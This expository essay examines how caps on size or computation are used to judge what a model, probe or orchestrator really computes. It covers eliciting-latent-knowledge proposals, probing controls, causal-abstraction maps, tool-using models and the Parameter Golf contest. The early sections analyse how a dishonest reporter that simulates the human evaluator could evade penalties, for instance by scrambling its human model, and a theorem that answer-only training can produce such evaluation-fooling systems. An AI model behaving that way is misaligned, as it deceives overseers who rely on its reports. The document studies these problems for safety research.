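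Another proposal compresses the predictor's state before the reporter sees it. A separate model discards as much as possible while keeping enough to answer a large set of questions. Having less information about the video should make it harder for the reporter to work out what people will believe. But the compressor can simulate the human itself and pass on the human's conclusions, because the proposal limits what the reporter receives and doesn't count the compressor's own computation. Those conclusions take up very little space, less than a faithful summary would, because they leave out everything that means nothing to people. The Alignment Research Center was unsure whether a compressor could do this efficiently, because the obvious method lists every possible world.

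One prize category reversed the exempt call by letting the predictor hand part of its work to a second AI system that reasons with the human model of the world. The reporter translates the state in both directions. Honest translation would save the predictor work, but simulating the human would not, because the reporter would have to complete the human's reasoning before it could describe the situation. However, the reporter could also describe an imaginary room with a computer in the corner, running exactly the program that the predictor needs, and say that everything depends on the output. The second system would then work out what the computer prints, so the predictor would get its calculation done from a description that has almost nothing to do with the real room.

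Some entrants wanted to limit changes to the reporter instead, by training a series of gradually stronger predictors and penalizing only the difference between each reporter and the next. If the first reporter is honest, small updates might keep it honest. This can fail if the predictor develops a second way of representing the world that at first has very little influence on its forecasts. An honest reporter must then add a whole new translator at once, which is a bigger change than a dishonest reporter makes by adding a simulator for the new part.

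A simulator could also evade proposals to detect it by its contents. The designer could penalize a reporter whose human model another AI system might be able to reuse to predict human behaviour, but the reporter can store that model in scrambled form. If simulation takes much less computation than translation, it may still take less after scrambling. Scrambling also defeats attempts to extend the penalty on reporters that work with many predictors to those that someone could easily adapt to other predictors.

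### How large an honest reporter may have to be

Most of these counterexamples assume that translation needs more resources as the predictor grows. Christiano thinks a translator can be arbitrarily complex in absolute terms, but not relative to its predictor. He counts a predictor as knowing a fact only if it behaves differently depending on that fact and predicts better as a result. The predictor already contains the calculation that achieves this, so a translator should need no more than the predictor's own complexity, plus an amount that depends on the human model. For example, it might always need 0.1 per cent of the predictor's size.

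This is a reason not to cap the reporter at a fixed number of parameters. If a translator has to be 0.1 per cent of the predictor's size, a predictor with 10¹² parameters needs a translator with 10⁹. A cap of 10⁸ would exclude that translator but might admit a simulator, whose size doesn't depend on the predictor. A cap set as a percentage of the predictor's size could admit both, and which one the reporter learned would depend on the rest of the training.

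Other researchers object that many questions need calculations the predictor never does. The predictor may represent the coordinates of the diamond and the walls without working out whether the diamond is inside. That step is short, but other questions could require arbitrarily long ones. They also point out that a screen in front of the camera would stop what happens behind it from affecting the video, so Christiano's definition might not count those events, even though the diamond's owner wants to know about them. If there is no limit on how much computation the honest answer can take relative to the predictor, no training process with finite computation can be sure of finding a translator.

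One proposed definition of knowledge uses a cap to draw the line. It allows a program to read a full record of the predictor's run at no charge. A fact counts as known at level L if such a program can give the correct answer and satisfies

K + log T < L

where K is the program's length and T its running time. The program may decline to answer in other situations, but every answer it gives must be right. An encrypted book in the predictor's memory doesn't count as knowledge at any modest level, because decoding it would take too long. The definition would make no sense without free reads, since every program would have to include the predictor. It still leaves somebody to choose L, and the logarithm makes time cheap. If the logarithm is to base 2, raising L by 40 allows a program of the same length about a trillion times as many steps.

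### When training looks only at answers

Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) prove in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* that feedback on answers alone can't guarantee an honest system. They represent the system, its surroundings and its evaluator in a causal diagram, where arrows show which variables influence which others. An answer is honest if it gives the most likely value according to the system's own model of the world. An evaluation simulator, such as the human simulator, gives the answer that the evaluator will consider correct.

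Their main theorem concerns an evaluator that makes no mistakes on the training situations but makes some elsewhere. It also assumes that, as far as the developers know, the training method might produce any system that performs perfectly in training. Under these conditions, training may produce an evaluation simulator. The proof is that a system that aims to match the evaluator behaves the same in training as one that aims to give the most likely true answer, so it also performs perfectly there. It becomes dishonest where the evaluator goes wrong, for instance on computer code with faults too subtle for the human reviewer to notice.

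The theorem shows that this can happen, not that it is likely. If the evaluator makes predictable mistakes during training, Friedl and colleagues prove something stronger, that every system with perfect training performance is an evaluation simulator. A penalty then has to do more than break a tie. Suppose each wrong answer adds one unit of loss, and a share e of the training labels contains predictable mistakes. The honest reporter loses e more per question than the simulator, so training prefers it only if

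λ × (simulator's penalty − translator's penalty) > e.

The main theorem may not apply when training penalises size, time or upstream computation. The paper describes a system only by how it acts in each situation, which leaves out its parameter count and which parts of a predictor it reads. A designer who measures those things can distinguish reporters that behave identically in training, so training need no longer be indifferent between them. The theorem doesn't determine which one a given penalty will favour, and in the diamond example, counting only the reporter's own operations favours the simulator. Consistency checks judge only answers, so the paper's argument still applies to them if a dishonest reporter can pass them. They help if passing them dishonestly takes more resources than translating and the penalty counts those resources.

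Friedl and colleagues also assume that the system and its developers describe the world with the same variables. A translator could then look up the variable in the question, and a size penalty would probably favour it over a simulator that must contain the evaluator's reasoning. The counterexample to size penalties works only if the predictor's variables are very different from human ones. The designer of a reporter cap therefore needs evidence about how much the two sets of variables differ, which the size of the reporter doesn't provide.

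## Capping a probe or an explanation of a model

Researchers have long studied the inside of neural networks with *probes*, which resemble the reporter but are much simpler. A probe is a small classifier that reads a model's activations (the numbers its neurons produce while processing an input) and predicts one fact about the input, such as whether a word is a noun. Training adjusts only the probe, not the model. If the probe predicts well, researchers conclude that the activations represent the fact.

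The cap applies to the probe, but the probe's reads of the model's activations don't count toward it. As with the reporter, the designer wants the uncounted part to do the work. If the probe identifies nouns, for example, the cap is supposed to ensure that the model worked out which words are nouns and the probe only read the result. Hewitt and Liang (2019) point out in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* that a flexible enough probe with enough training data can learn any task from activations that preserve the whole input. Its accuracy then shows very little about the model.

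### Random tags as a control

To measure how much a probe can do by itself, Hewitt and Liang gave it a task the model can't have learned. They trained probes on ELMo, a 2018 language model, to assign one of 45 parts of speech to each word in about 40,000 English sentences. For the *control task*, they gave each word in the vocabulary a random tag and kept it the same in every sentence, so "dog" might always be an adverb. A probe can learn these tags only by memorizing them word by word. *Selectivity* is the probe's accuracy on the real tags minus its accuracy on the random ones.

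| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The 1,000-unit probe is no better than the others on real tags but memorizes far more random tags, so its 97.3 per cent accuracy is weaker evidence about ELMo. Dropout, which randomly switches off units during training and was the most popular way to restrain probes, didn't help consistently. In a probe with two hidden layers, it lowered selectivity from 4.2 to 3.4.

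The larger probes also often tagged "Systems" in "Environmental Systems Co." as a plural name, a mistake the linear probe made much less often. Hewitt and Liang suspect that the larger probes found separate signs of a plural and of a name, and that the probes themselves combined them.

Control tasks also have weaknesses. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) argues that they look nothing like language. "Love" can be a noun or a verb in real sentences but has only one tag in the control task, so the best solution is pure memorization. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions the assumption that only the probe can learn random tags. Its prompting method scored 74.48 per cent on random tags, which would make it the least selective probe in the comparison, although the paper's other tests suggested the opposite. If the model helps memorize the tags, low selectivity doesn't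 prove that the probe did the memorizing.

### Charging for the probe in bits

*Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (Voita and Titov, 2020) counts the probe's complexity instead of fixing its size in advance. In its setup, a sender has the activations and the correct tags, and a receiver has only the activations. The score is the number of bits the sender needs to transmit the tags, including the bits needed to describe the probe, as in a two-part code.

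They calculate this in two ways. A variational code counts the bits needed to send the probe's weights, and uses fewer bits for weights that don't need to be precise. An online code sends no weights, because the receiver rebuilds the probe from the tags already sent, as some text compressors do with a network. A probe that learns from few examples therefore gets a short code.

Code length and accuracy differ most clearly on ELMo's lowest layer, which represents each word without its context. A standard probe there was more accurate on random tags (96.3 per cent) than on real ones (93.7 per cent), because the random tags depend only on the word. But under the variational code, the random tags took 267 kilobits and the real ones 163. One layer up, the random tags took 470 kilobits and the real ones 85. The variational method also removes unneeded units from the probe during training. On ELMo's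 lowest layer, the probe's two hidden layers started with 1,000 units each and ended with 33 and 49 for the real tags, and 214 and 137 for the random ones.

Voita and Titov repeated the test with ten probe settings. On the lowest layer, the probe was more accurate on the random tags than on the real ones in eight settings, but the description length was shorter for the real tags in all ten. They also compared ELMo with a version that had random weights above the lowest layer, and the variational and online codes didn't always agree on which was better. For deciding whether two phrases refer to the same thing, the variational code needed 56.8 kilobits with the second layer of the trained model and 54.3 with that of the random one, while the online code needed 55 and 65. A designer who counts bits therefore still has to choose a code, and the choice can change which model looks better.

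### Probes in 2025 and 2026

Control tasks and description-length probes are both still in use. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research for AI safety, presents control tasks as the answer to the worry that high accuracy reflects the probe's capacity. *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages* (2025) applies Hewitt and Liang's random tags to new languages almost unchanged. Description-length probes are also now used outside grammar. *Evaluation Framework for Highlight Explanations of Context Utilisation in Language Models* (2025) uses one to evaluate explanations of what a model uses from its context.

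Researchers also design controls for a specific shortcut they suspect. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trains probes to predict which hidden states from a model's written reasoning will recover an answer when researchers patch them into another run. Earlier states succeed more often, so a probe could score well by detecting only a state's position. One control gives all states at the same position one random label, and another shuffles the real labels among states at the same position. The main probes beat the shuffled control in all 50 cases. On a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect probe scores 1, their average lead was 0.284 for the language model Llama 3.1 8B and 0.263 for Qwen 2.5 7B. Position therefore can't fully explain the probes' scores, but they may still rely on shortcuts that neither control covers.

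### Mapping a network onto an algorithm

A probe can show that information is present in a model, but not that the model uses it. Some researchers therefore change a network's activations to test whether it carries out a particular algorithm. Suppose a network sees two pairs of objects and must answer "yes" if the objects match in both pairs or in neither. A natural algorithm checks the left pair, checks the right pair and compares the results.

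To test this explanation, researchers run the network on two equal pairs, for which the correct output is "yes". They then replace the part of its activations that supposedly stores the left result with the values from an input whose left pair is unequal, and check whether the network's output changes to "no", as the algorithm's would. Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of such swaps in which the network's output matches the algorithm's.

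Finding the right part is difficult because trained networks usually spread a variable over many neurons. Researchers therefore use an *alignment map*, a reversible function that converts a layer's activations into new coordinates, then swap some of those coordinates and apply the map backwards. According to *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025), earlier work on the pairs task found no set of neurons that matched the algorithm directly, but rotating the coordinates was enough. The algorithm is meant to be a short explanation, but its length normally doesn't include the map.

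Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that the test becomes empty if the map can be any reversible function. Any algorithm for a task then matches any network, under five assumptions:

- The possible inputs are countable, as all finite texts are.
- Every layer preserves all the information in the input.
- At every layer, some setting of the activations leads to each possible output.
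- The network has enough neurons, in a suitable order, to hold the algorithm's variables, with at least one to spare in each layer.
- The network solves the task.

The proof builds the map one layer at a time. Since each layer preserves the input, the map can compute the value of every variable in the algorithm. It uses the spare neurons to store what it will need later. After a swap, it selects activations that make the network give the output the algorithm requires, and the third assumption guarantees that such activations exist. The map therefore carries out the algorithm's computation and uses the network to store the input and output the answer.

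The proof shows only that such a map exists, so Sutter and colleagues tested whether training could find one. On the pairs task, linear maps matched the algorithm much less closely in the third layer than in earlier ones, which seemed to show where the network stores its intermediate results. But with a ten-layer reversible network as the map, the match was nearly perfect in every layer. The most complex maps scored over 80 per cent even on networks with random weights, which the theorem doesn't cover because they don't solve the task.

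The researchers then used Pythia, a family of small language models, and sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", where the next word should be "Juana". The algorithm has one intermediate variable, which records the order of the names. Models with 31 and 70 million parameters never learned the task, but the researchers could still match the algorithm to them. With an eight-layer map, the match was almost perfect for a 410-million-parameter model both before and throughout training, although the model started to learn the task only after about 3,000 steps.

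Training didn't always find a map. On the pairs task, an algorithm that first copies one of the four objects scored near 50 per cent with every kind of map. Sutter and colleagues suspect that their non-linear map was too small. In the experiment with names, the map failed when the test used names absent from its training data. Testing on new names can therefore show that a map has memorized its examples, but Sutter and colleagues also found that maps can generalize to unseen inputs of a familiar kind.

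### Rocks and walls that run programs

Philosophers faced a similar problem earlier, when debating whether a mind is a kind of computation. In 1988 Hilary Putnam argued that every ordinary physical object implements every finite automaton, an abstract machine that moves between a limited number of states by fixed rules. Chalmers (1996), in *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?*, explains the argument with a machine that alternates between states A and B.

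A rock's physical states in seven successive minutes, s1 to s7, all differ because the surroundings constantly affect the rock. If we define A as "s1, s3, s5 or s7" and B as "s2, s4 or s6", the rock goes through ABABABA, just like the machine. Similar definitions work for any other automaton without input. So if having a mind is just a matter of implementing the right automaton, rocks have minds. Putnam concluded that this view of the mind is wrong.

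Searle (1990), in *Is the Brain a Digital Computer?*, says that the wall behind him is running the word processor WordStar, because some pattern in the movement of its molecules has the same structure as the program. He thinks a tighter definition of computation could probably block this result. His deeper objection is that physics alone doesn't make anything a 0 or a 1, and that somebody has to interpret it as one.

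Chalmers replies that Putnam's rock reproduces only one run of the machine. If an automaton's rules take it from state A to state B, an object that implements it must be one that would move to B if it were in A, however it had got there. Slightly different weather could have sent the rock into a different state. The automaton's rules also cover states that never came up in those seven minutes, and nothing in the rock corresponds to them.

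This requirement is easier to meet than it looks. Chalmers shows that any object containing a reliable clock and a dial with enough settings implements every automaton that takes no input. If the object also keeps a record of its inputs, it implements every automaton with the same outward behaviour. A device that always prints 0 would then implement a machine that tests whether numbers are prime and prints 0 whatever the result. Chalmers therefore requires states with many parts, each in its own physical region and each affecting the others as the program specifies. An object can still fake this by copying its whole state into every part at each step, but with three parts it would grow about 5 × 10⁴⁷ times larger in 100 steps.

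Bishop (2002), in *Counterfactuals cannot count*, defends a weaker claim, that every open physical system reproduces an automaton's states over a limited period. Chalmers himself mentions a related puzzle from Tim Maudlin, who asked how blocking an unused connection could change anyone's conscious experience. *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence?* (2025) also notes arguments on Putnam's side that a mapping can cover even transitions that never happen, if it may define physical states arbitrarily.

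Interchange interventions test what a network would do under other conditions, as Chalmers wanted, but Sutter's theorem still applies because the map can mix all the neurons in a layer. Chalmers's rule that each part must have its own region would exclude such a map, but the rule would also exclude the rotation that worked on the pairs task, so it is too strict for many trained networks.

### A waterfall that plays chess

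In *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* (2011), the computer scientist Scott Aaronson asks how anyone would use such a mapping. A waterfall turns each starting state into a final state, and with suitable labels for these states, it can be interpreted as running a chess program. But to get a move from it, a player has to encode the position as a starting state and decode the final state as a move.

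Aaronson expects that any procedure for translating between chess and the waterfall would solve the chess problem by itself. He conjectures that for every chess program that consults a waterfall, there is an equally good program that doesn't consult one and needs about the same time and memory. His test is therefore whether the translation takes less time and memory than solving the problem without the waterfall. The prime-testing example fails this test because writing the mapping from the device's records to the machine's states requires running the prime test.

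Complexity theorists apply the same principle when they compare problems by translating one into another. To identify the hardest problems in P, the class of problems with polynomial-time algorithms, they can't allow every polynomial-time translation, because a translation could solve the original problem itself without using the other one. They commonly limit the translation to logarithmic memory, which most of them believe is too little to solve every problem in P.

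### Comparing the decoder with the work

The practical rule for probes and alignment maps is to measure the decoder's size, then compare it with that of the smallest decoder that does equally well without the trained model. The forwarding program passes this test because its 19 bytes can't produce answers without the model that `ask` calls. A chess program that uses a waterfall as a subroutine fails because it plays just as well without the waterfall.

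The smallest alternative is usually unknown, but researchers can train the same kind of decoder on the raw input or on an untrained copy of the model. Voita and Titov's part-of-speech results show why both comparisons matter. Under the variational code, the tags took 483 kilobits with context-free word vectors, 273 with random layers on top, and 209 with the trained first layer. The trained layer saves 274 kilobits compared with the word vectors, but random layers save 210 of those, so only 64 depend on training.

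The same comparison applies to explanations. An eight-layer map matched the algorithm to an untrained Pythia model almost perfectly, so an equally good match with the trained model is no evidence that the trained model uses the algorithm. One- and two-layer maps reached a perfect match only as training advanced, which is better evidence. Sutter and colleagues offer no general rule for how complex a map may be. They found the linear results more convincing because they tracked the model's performance more closely, but couldn't justify that intuition formally. Even linear maps sometimes scored higher than the model's accuracy, so these maps may have learned part of the task themselves.

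### Features that are costly to read

A tight cap on a probe can also hide information that the model does represent. Even after Hewitt and Liang tuned their probes for selectivity, the most accurate ones for grammatical links between words had hidden layers, which suggests that simpler probes miss some of what ELMo represents. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* describes small recurrent networks that store a sequence by using a vector's direction to identify a symbol and its magnitude to give the symbol's position, so a linear map can't separate them.

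It is uncertain how common this is in large language models. The same paper reports no known pretrained language model in which a non-linear representation carries a causal variable, while Sutter and colleagues see strong evidence that neural networks encode some concepts non-linearly. A failed search with linear probes can also wrongly suggest that a representation is non-linear. A model trained on Othello at first seemed to represent the board non-linearly, but later work cast doubt on this.

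Aaronson's test is less strict than a fixed cap because it allows a decoder to use many operations if solving the problem from the input would take even more. If a decoder needs 10⁹ operations and solving the problem from the input takes 10¹⁵, the model has evidently done most of the computation. The test is least useful for facts that are easy to compute from the input, such as parts of speech. A model might represent them in a scrambled form that takes more computation to decode than tagging the sentence again. The model would then get no credit, even if it uses the scrambled form in everything it does.

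A capped probe can therefore give an auditor much better evidence that a model has recognized a camera as broken than that it hasn't. If the probe finds nothing, the model may lack the information, or reading it may take a larger probe. Raising the cap makes such information easier to find but also gives the probe more capacity to compute the answer itself, so the auditor has to rerun the controls at each new size.

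## Capping a model's parameters while its tools are free

A language model can be tiny next to the tools it calls, just as a probe is tiny next to the network it reads. Many models now answer questions using databases, code interpreters or other models, none of which add to their parameter counts. A parameter cap therefore limits different things depending on whether the tool supplies facts, calculations or the abilities of a larger model.

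### Facts in weights and facts in a database

Houliston, Odonnat and colleagues (2025), in *Provable Benefits of In-Tool Learning for Large Language Models*, compare models that store facts in their parameters with models that look them up. A fact here consists of a name, an attribute and a value, such as a person, "birthplace" and "Germany". The limit on stored facts comes from a counting argument. P parameters of b bits each have at most 2^(bP) possible settings, and every possible set of facts needs a different one, so

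P ≥ (number of names / b) × (sum over attributes of log₂ of the number of possible values).

The experiments use four attributes with 7, 16,800, 213 and 100 possible values, or about 31 bits per person. At 16 bits per parameter, a model needs at least 2 million parameters to store the attributes of a million people. Real models store less per parameter. Houliston and colleagues cite measurements of about 2 bits, and at that rate a model capped at a billion parameters can store the attributes of only about 64 million people.

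Looking facts up removes this limit. Houliston and colleagues prove that a transformer with at most eight layers can answer correctly from any database of this kind, provided that queries and answers fit in its context window. The transformer identifies the attribute in the question, writes a query, copies the name into it, and copies the returned value into the answer. The number of parameters it needs grows at most with the square of the number of attributes and doesn't depend on how many people are in the database. The cap still limits how many kinds of query the model can make, but not how many facts it can retrieve.

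The researchers tested this with transformers of 2,000 to 600,000 parameters. To recall at least 95 per cent of the facts, a model without a database needed about eight more parameters for each additional fact. When the model could query a database, the required size stopped growing at around 1,000 facts. With fewer facts, the models mostly memorized the training database even though they could query it, and on a new database they did worse than a model that always gives the same answer. A designer who looks for offloading only on a small dataset could therefore miss it.

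The bound assumes that the facts are unrelated. When members of a family shared a birthplace, address and occupation, models without a database needed fewer parameters because they could store the pattern once. Real knowledge has many such patterns, so counting facts overstates the number of parameters needed to store them.

Developers also have ordinary reasons to prefer lookups. Houliston and colleagues fine-tuned existing models of 135 million to 8 billion parameters on up to 50,000 facts. Memorizing many facts made the models, especially the smaller ones, worse at an unrelated language test. Learning to query a database instead left their scores almost unchanged, and took fewer than 20 training steps once there were enough facts.

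### Tools with memory

A tool can also store a model's intermediate results. *When Does Tool Use Increase the Expressive Power of Finite-Precision Recurrent Models?* (Zubić, Li and colleagues, 2026) studies models that read one token at a time and keep an internal state of fixed size. If the tool's memory can be in only |M| states, about log₂|M| extra bits of internal state can replace it. About 10 bits can therefore replace a tool with 1,000 states, and about 8 million can replace a one-megabyte scratchpad.

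Zubić and colleagues prove that a small fixed model with an unlimited tape as its tool can carry out any computation a Turing machine can, even if the model can only read, write and move one cell at a time. A designer can prevent this by limiting the tool's memory and counting it together with the model's own. This count leaves out the tool's code, which may be long even if the tool stores little between calls.

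The number of tool calls matters too. *To Infinity and Beyond* (Malach, Saremi and colleagues, 2025) proves that models with fixed memory eventually fail on tasks with ever more possible answers, such as adding longer and longer numbers. They fail even if they can write out their reasoning and make one tool call. After the call, the rest of the answer must come from the model's internal state, which has too few possible values to produce every answer.

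With repeated calls and suitable training data, such models can learn any tractable task of this kind at any length. In one experiment, a model trained on sums of up to five digits could add 1,000-digit numbers when it could read and write to an external memory.

### What a code interpreter adds

Some tools replace a rule instead of a list of facts. *T1* (2025) considers a model that checks whether a + b = c for numbers below M. Memorizing every case takes information that grows with M³, while a model that calls a checking tool can store none of it. But addition has a short rule that a model could learn, so the tool may save calculation more than storage.

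Lin and Xu (2025), in *Understanding Tool-Integrated Reasoning*, give two arguments that a code interpreter extends what a language model can do. The first concerns which outputs a model has any real chance of producing. Suppose a correct solution must contain the output of a random function, which returns m unpredictable bits. A model that can call the function gets those bits directly, but a model limited to text has to guess them, with probability 2⁻ᵐ of success. This argument works only if the model can't compute the function itself. But Python runs ordinary algorithms, whose steps a model could in principle carry out in writing.

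The second argument is closer to practice because it limits the number of tokens. A Python loop that tests ten million numbers takes a few dozen tokens, and would take about as many for a billion. Writing out the ten million tests in words takes at least ten million tokens. Lin and Xu conclude that for any token budget, there are problem sizes at which a method fits the budget only with an interpreter.

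That conclusion depends on three conditions. The text-only model must follow the same method step by step, even if a shortcut exists, as one does for adding the numbers from 1 to 10 million. The input must be short or already stored where the code can reach it. One of Lin and Xu's examples solves 1,000 equations in 1,000 unknowns with a single line of code, but the million coefficients would use up most budgets if the prompt had to contain them. The interpreter's running time must also not count. The argument doesn't depend on the number of parameters, so it applies to any model large enough to write the program.

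Lin and Xu tested this on Qwen3-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters, using 512 difficult competition problems in mathematics.

| | One attempt | At least one success in 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Text only | 35.9% | 68.4% |
| With Python interpreter | 51.3% | 82.0% |

Of all the problems in the set, 15.4 per cent were solved over 256 attempts only by the interpreter version, and 1.8 per cent only by the text-only version. The text-only version seems to be the original Qwen3-8B, so the interpreter version's additional training may explain part of the gain. Both versions have the same number of parameters, so a parameter cap would treat them alike.

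The interpreter did more than arithmetic. One problem was to count the pairs of whole numbers up to 100 for which a certain polygon exists. The model derived an equation by reasoning in text, then wrote a short program that tested all 10,000 pairs and counted 940. Even on the problems that a grading model rated least suited to computation, the interpreter raised the success rate over 256 attempts by about 9 percentage points.

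A model's reliance on tools can also change while its size stays the same and its accuracy stays about the same. Lin and Xu trained another version to call the interpreter earlier. It averaged 3.3 calls per problem instead of 1.3, with about the same accuracy on a standard competition test.

### Larger models as tools

A small model gains most when the tool is a much larger model. In *ToolOrchestra*, Su, Diao and colleagues (2025) trained Orchestrator, an 8-billion-parameter model again based on Qwen3-8B, to divide up tasks and delegate parts of them. It can use web search, a code interpreter, specialised models for mathematics and code, and general models such as OpenAI's GPT-5. It can take up to 50 turns per task.

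Training scores each attempt by whether it solves the task, what it costs, how long it takes and which tools it uses. The cost is the price of all input and output tokens at commercial rates, so it includes the larger models. Within each batch of attempts at the same task, training rescales every quantity to run from 0 for the worst value to 1 for the best. If the attempts cost between 2 and 12 cents, one that costs 4 cents gets 0.8 for cost. For tool use, 1 means the most calls. The reward is then

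R = p₁m₁ + p₂m₂ + … if the attempt solves the task, and R = 0 otherwise,

where the m are the rescaled quantities and the p are weights between 0 and 1 that represent the user's preferences. A failed attempt gets nothing however little it spends, so saving money by giving up is never worthwhile. If every attempt in a batch succeeds, the success term drops out, and only cost, time and tool preferences distinguish them.

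Su and colleagues tested the result on three benchmarks. Humanity's Last Exam (HLE) consists of expert-level questions in many subjects, FRAMES requires combining facts from several Wikipedia articles, and τ²-Bench simulates customer service. Costs are in US cents per question, averaged over HLE and FRAMES.

| Model | Tools | HLE | FRAMES | τ²-Bench | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | none | 3.2 | 24.2 | – | 0.2 |
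| Qwen3-8B | basic | 4.7 | 26.5 | 40.7 | 1.3 |
| Qwen3-8B | basic and other models | 30.6 | 68.9 | 72.3 | 27.6 |
| Orchestrator | basic and other models | 37.1 | 76.3 | 80.2 | 9.2 |
| GPT-5 | none | 23.4 | 66.3 | – | 6.2 |
| GPT-5 | basic | 35.1 | 74.0 | 77.7 | 30.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | basic | 19.8 | 63.5 | 46.0 | 76.2 |

The Orchestrator beats GPT-5 with basic tools on all three benchmarks at about 30 per cent of the cost. The result on τ²-Bench is less clear, because Su and colleagues could not reproduce the score of 84.2 that OpenAI reported for GPT-5. GPT-5 without tools is cheaper than the Orchestrator but much worse on HLE.

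The first three rows matter more for a parameter cap. They all use the same model, without additional training. Search and code raise its HLE score by 1.5 points, and access to other models raises it by another 25.9. Training then adds 6.5 points and cuts the cost by two thirds.

The untrained model behaves much like the forwarding program. In a pilot test, Su and colleagues told it to get the best results at the lowest cost, and it still passed the work to GPT-5 in 73 per cent of cases. Across the benchmarks, it called GPT-5 an average of 6.0 times per task. The trained Orchestrator called GPT-5 an average of 1.6 times per task, but also made about three calls to other models. Charging for calls during training therefore reduced offloading to GPT-5 but did not end it.

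The Orchestrator's score also depends on which models it can call. With a different set that excluded GPT-5 and included Claude Opus 4.1, its HLE score fell from 37.1 to 22.0. Its parameters were the same, although unfamiliarity with the new models may account for some of the drop. Access to more models doesn't always help. When GPT-5 itself had the full set of models, it sent most of its calls to the weaker GPT-5-mini, and its HLE score fell to 21.2.

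### Orchestrators after ToolOrchestra

Several later systems use small models in the same way. *Learning to Orchestrate Agents in Natural Language with the Conductor* (2025) describes a 7-billion-parameter model that writes instructions for larger ones and outperforms each of them on difficult reasoning tests. It can also call itself as a worker, so a single request can start further rounds of orchestration.

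*SciOrch* (2026) uses an 8-billion-parameter model to direct 16 commercial models on scientific questions. In preliminary trials, a 4-billion-parameter version failed to divide tasks into valid parts. A tight enough cap can therefore still rule out complicated orchestration, but it does not stop a model from forwarding the whole task to another model.

The share of work sent to the strongest model varies with the task. During the training of *E³-Orch* (2026), the share of calls to the weaker of two models rose from 62 to 77 per cent on GAIA, a test for general assistants. On ALFWorld, a set of simulated household tasks, the share fell from 55 to 32 per cent. An average over one set of tasks may therefore be a poor predictor of how much work is offloaded on another.

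Orchestrators are also sold as ordinary models. Sakana AI's *Sakana Fugu* announcement of April 2026 describes the product as a small language model that learns to call others. The Decoder reports that it builds partly on the Conductor research. The *Sakana Fugu* product page offers the whole system as one model through a single programming interface. According to Sakana AI's *Introducing Fugu Max and Fugu Ultra v2* (2026), Fugu Max draws on the company's largest pool of models so far. Such a product can gain abilities from new models in the pool while the orchestrator's parameter count stays the same.

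### How much of the compute the cap covers

Running a language model takes about 2 FLOP per parameter per token, a third of the usual estimate for training. If a model uses only some of its parameters on each token, only those *active* parameters count. Suppose an orchestrator with 8 billion parameters writes 5,000 tokens and makes ten calls to a model with 400 billion active parameters, which writes 5,000 tokens per call. These round numbers are illustrative, not published figures for GPT-5.

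- Orchestrator: 2 × (8 × 10⁹) × 5,000 = 8 × 10¹³ FLOP
- Ten calls: 2 × (4 × 10¹¹) × 50,000 = 4 × 10¹⁶ FLOP

The orchestrator does about 0.2 per cent of the work, so a cap on its parameters doesn't cover the other 99.8 per cent. The capped parameter count would be 8 billion whether the orchestrator made no calls or a thousand.

The calculation covers only the tokens that the models write. If the orchestrator also reads all 50,000 tokens of the replies, its share rises to about 2 per cent, but the larger model also has to read the orchestrator's instructions, which lowers that share. The trained Orchestrator averages 1.6 calls to GPT-5. With that many calls instead of ten, the orchestrator's share of the writing is still only 1.2 per cent. The prices in Su and colleagues' experiment suggest a similar imbalance. The untrained Qwen3-8B cost 1.3 cents per question with basic tools and 27.6 cents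 with other models, so about 95 per cent of the cost came with access to those models.

FLOP would be the wrong measure for some other tools. A database lookup takes very little compute but can replace billions of parameters' worth of storage. Running a program that tests 10,000 polygons takes far less compute than the model uses to write it, yet the model might never have finished the same tests in text. A designer can judge what a parameter cap misses by counting stored bytes for a database, running time and memory for an interpreter, and parameters and FLOP for another model.

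### When tools make oversight easier

An overseer may also want a model to offload work to its tools. A fact in a database has a definite place where a person can read, correct or delete it. Finding the same fact among a model's parameters may require a probe, which adds uncertainty about what the probe itself computed. Code is also easier to check than a calculation inside a network. An auditor can read the polygon program, confirm that it covers all 10,000 pairs and run it again.

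Tool calls can also leave a log of what the model sent, what the tool returned and when. An overseer can block a particular tool or require approval before the model uses it. Removing an ability from a model's parameters is much harder, especially once other people have copies. For oversight, a small model with a documented database and a restricted interpreter may be preferable to a large model that does everything internally.

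Such a system is often cheaper too, as the Orchestrator is, but not always. Houliston and colleagues point out that a model can answer directly from memorized facts, whereas a lookup takes extra tokens and an external call.

How useful the log is depends on the tool. A record of a database query shows where a value came from, provided the model used the reply. An auditor shouldn't assume it did, because in Houliston and colleagues' smaller experiments, models with a database still memorized facts. A simple check is to change the entry, ask again, and see whether the answer changes.

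A record of a call to GPT-5 shows the question and the reply but not how GPT-5 produced the reply. If a provider sells an orchestrator and its tools as one model, the customer may also need the provider's records to find out which models produced an answer.

If the cap is meant to limit what the system can do, even a fully transparent tool may have to count toward it, because a database of dangerous instructions is dangerous even when people can inspect it.

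## A 16 MB limit in practice: OpenAI's Parameter Golf contest

In spring 2026 OpenAI ran Parameter Golf, a public contest to train the best language model that fits into 16 megabytes. The rules allowed no outside database or larger model, so entrants could not offload work in the usual ways. But the limit applied to the submitted file, and a program can learn a great deal during evaluation.

### The rules and the score

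OpenAI scheduled the contest for 18 March to 30 April 2026. According to OpenAI's *What Parameter Golf taught us*, more than 1,000 people sent in over 2,000 submissions. They submitted their entries on the code-sharing site GitHub as *pull requests*, which are public proposals to add code to a project, each with its own discussion thread. Many entrants began their pull request titles with "Record".

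The FAQ for entrants limited a submission to 16,000,000 bytes for one script plus the compressed model weights. Each submission had ten minutes to train on eight H100s, Nvidia's data-centre chips, and a separate ten minutes for evaluation on the same hardware. The program could not use the network during evaluation, and any training data it used had to be included in the 16 MB. Otherwise the organizers encouraged "aggressive, creative evaluation strategies".

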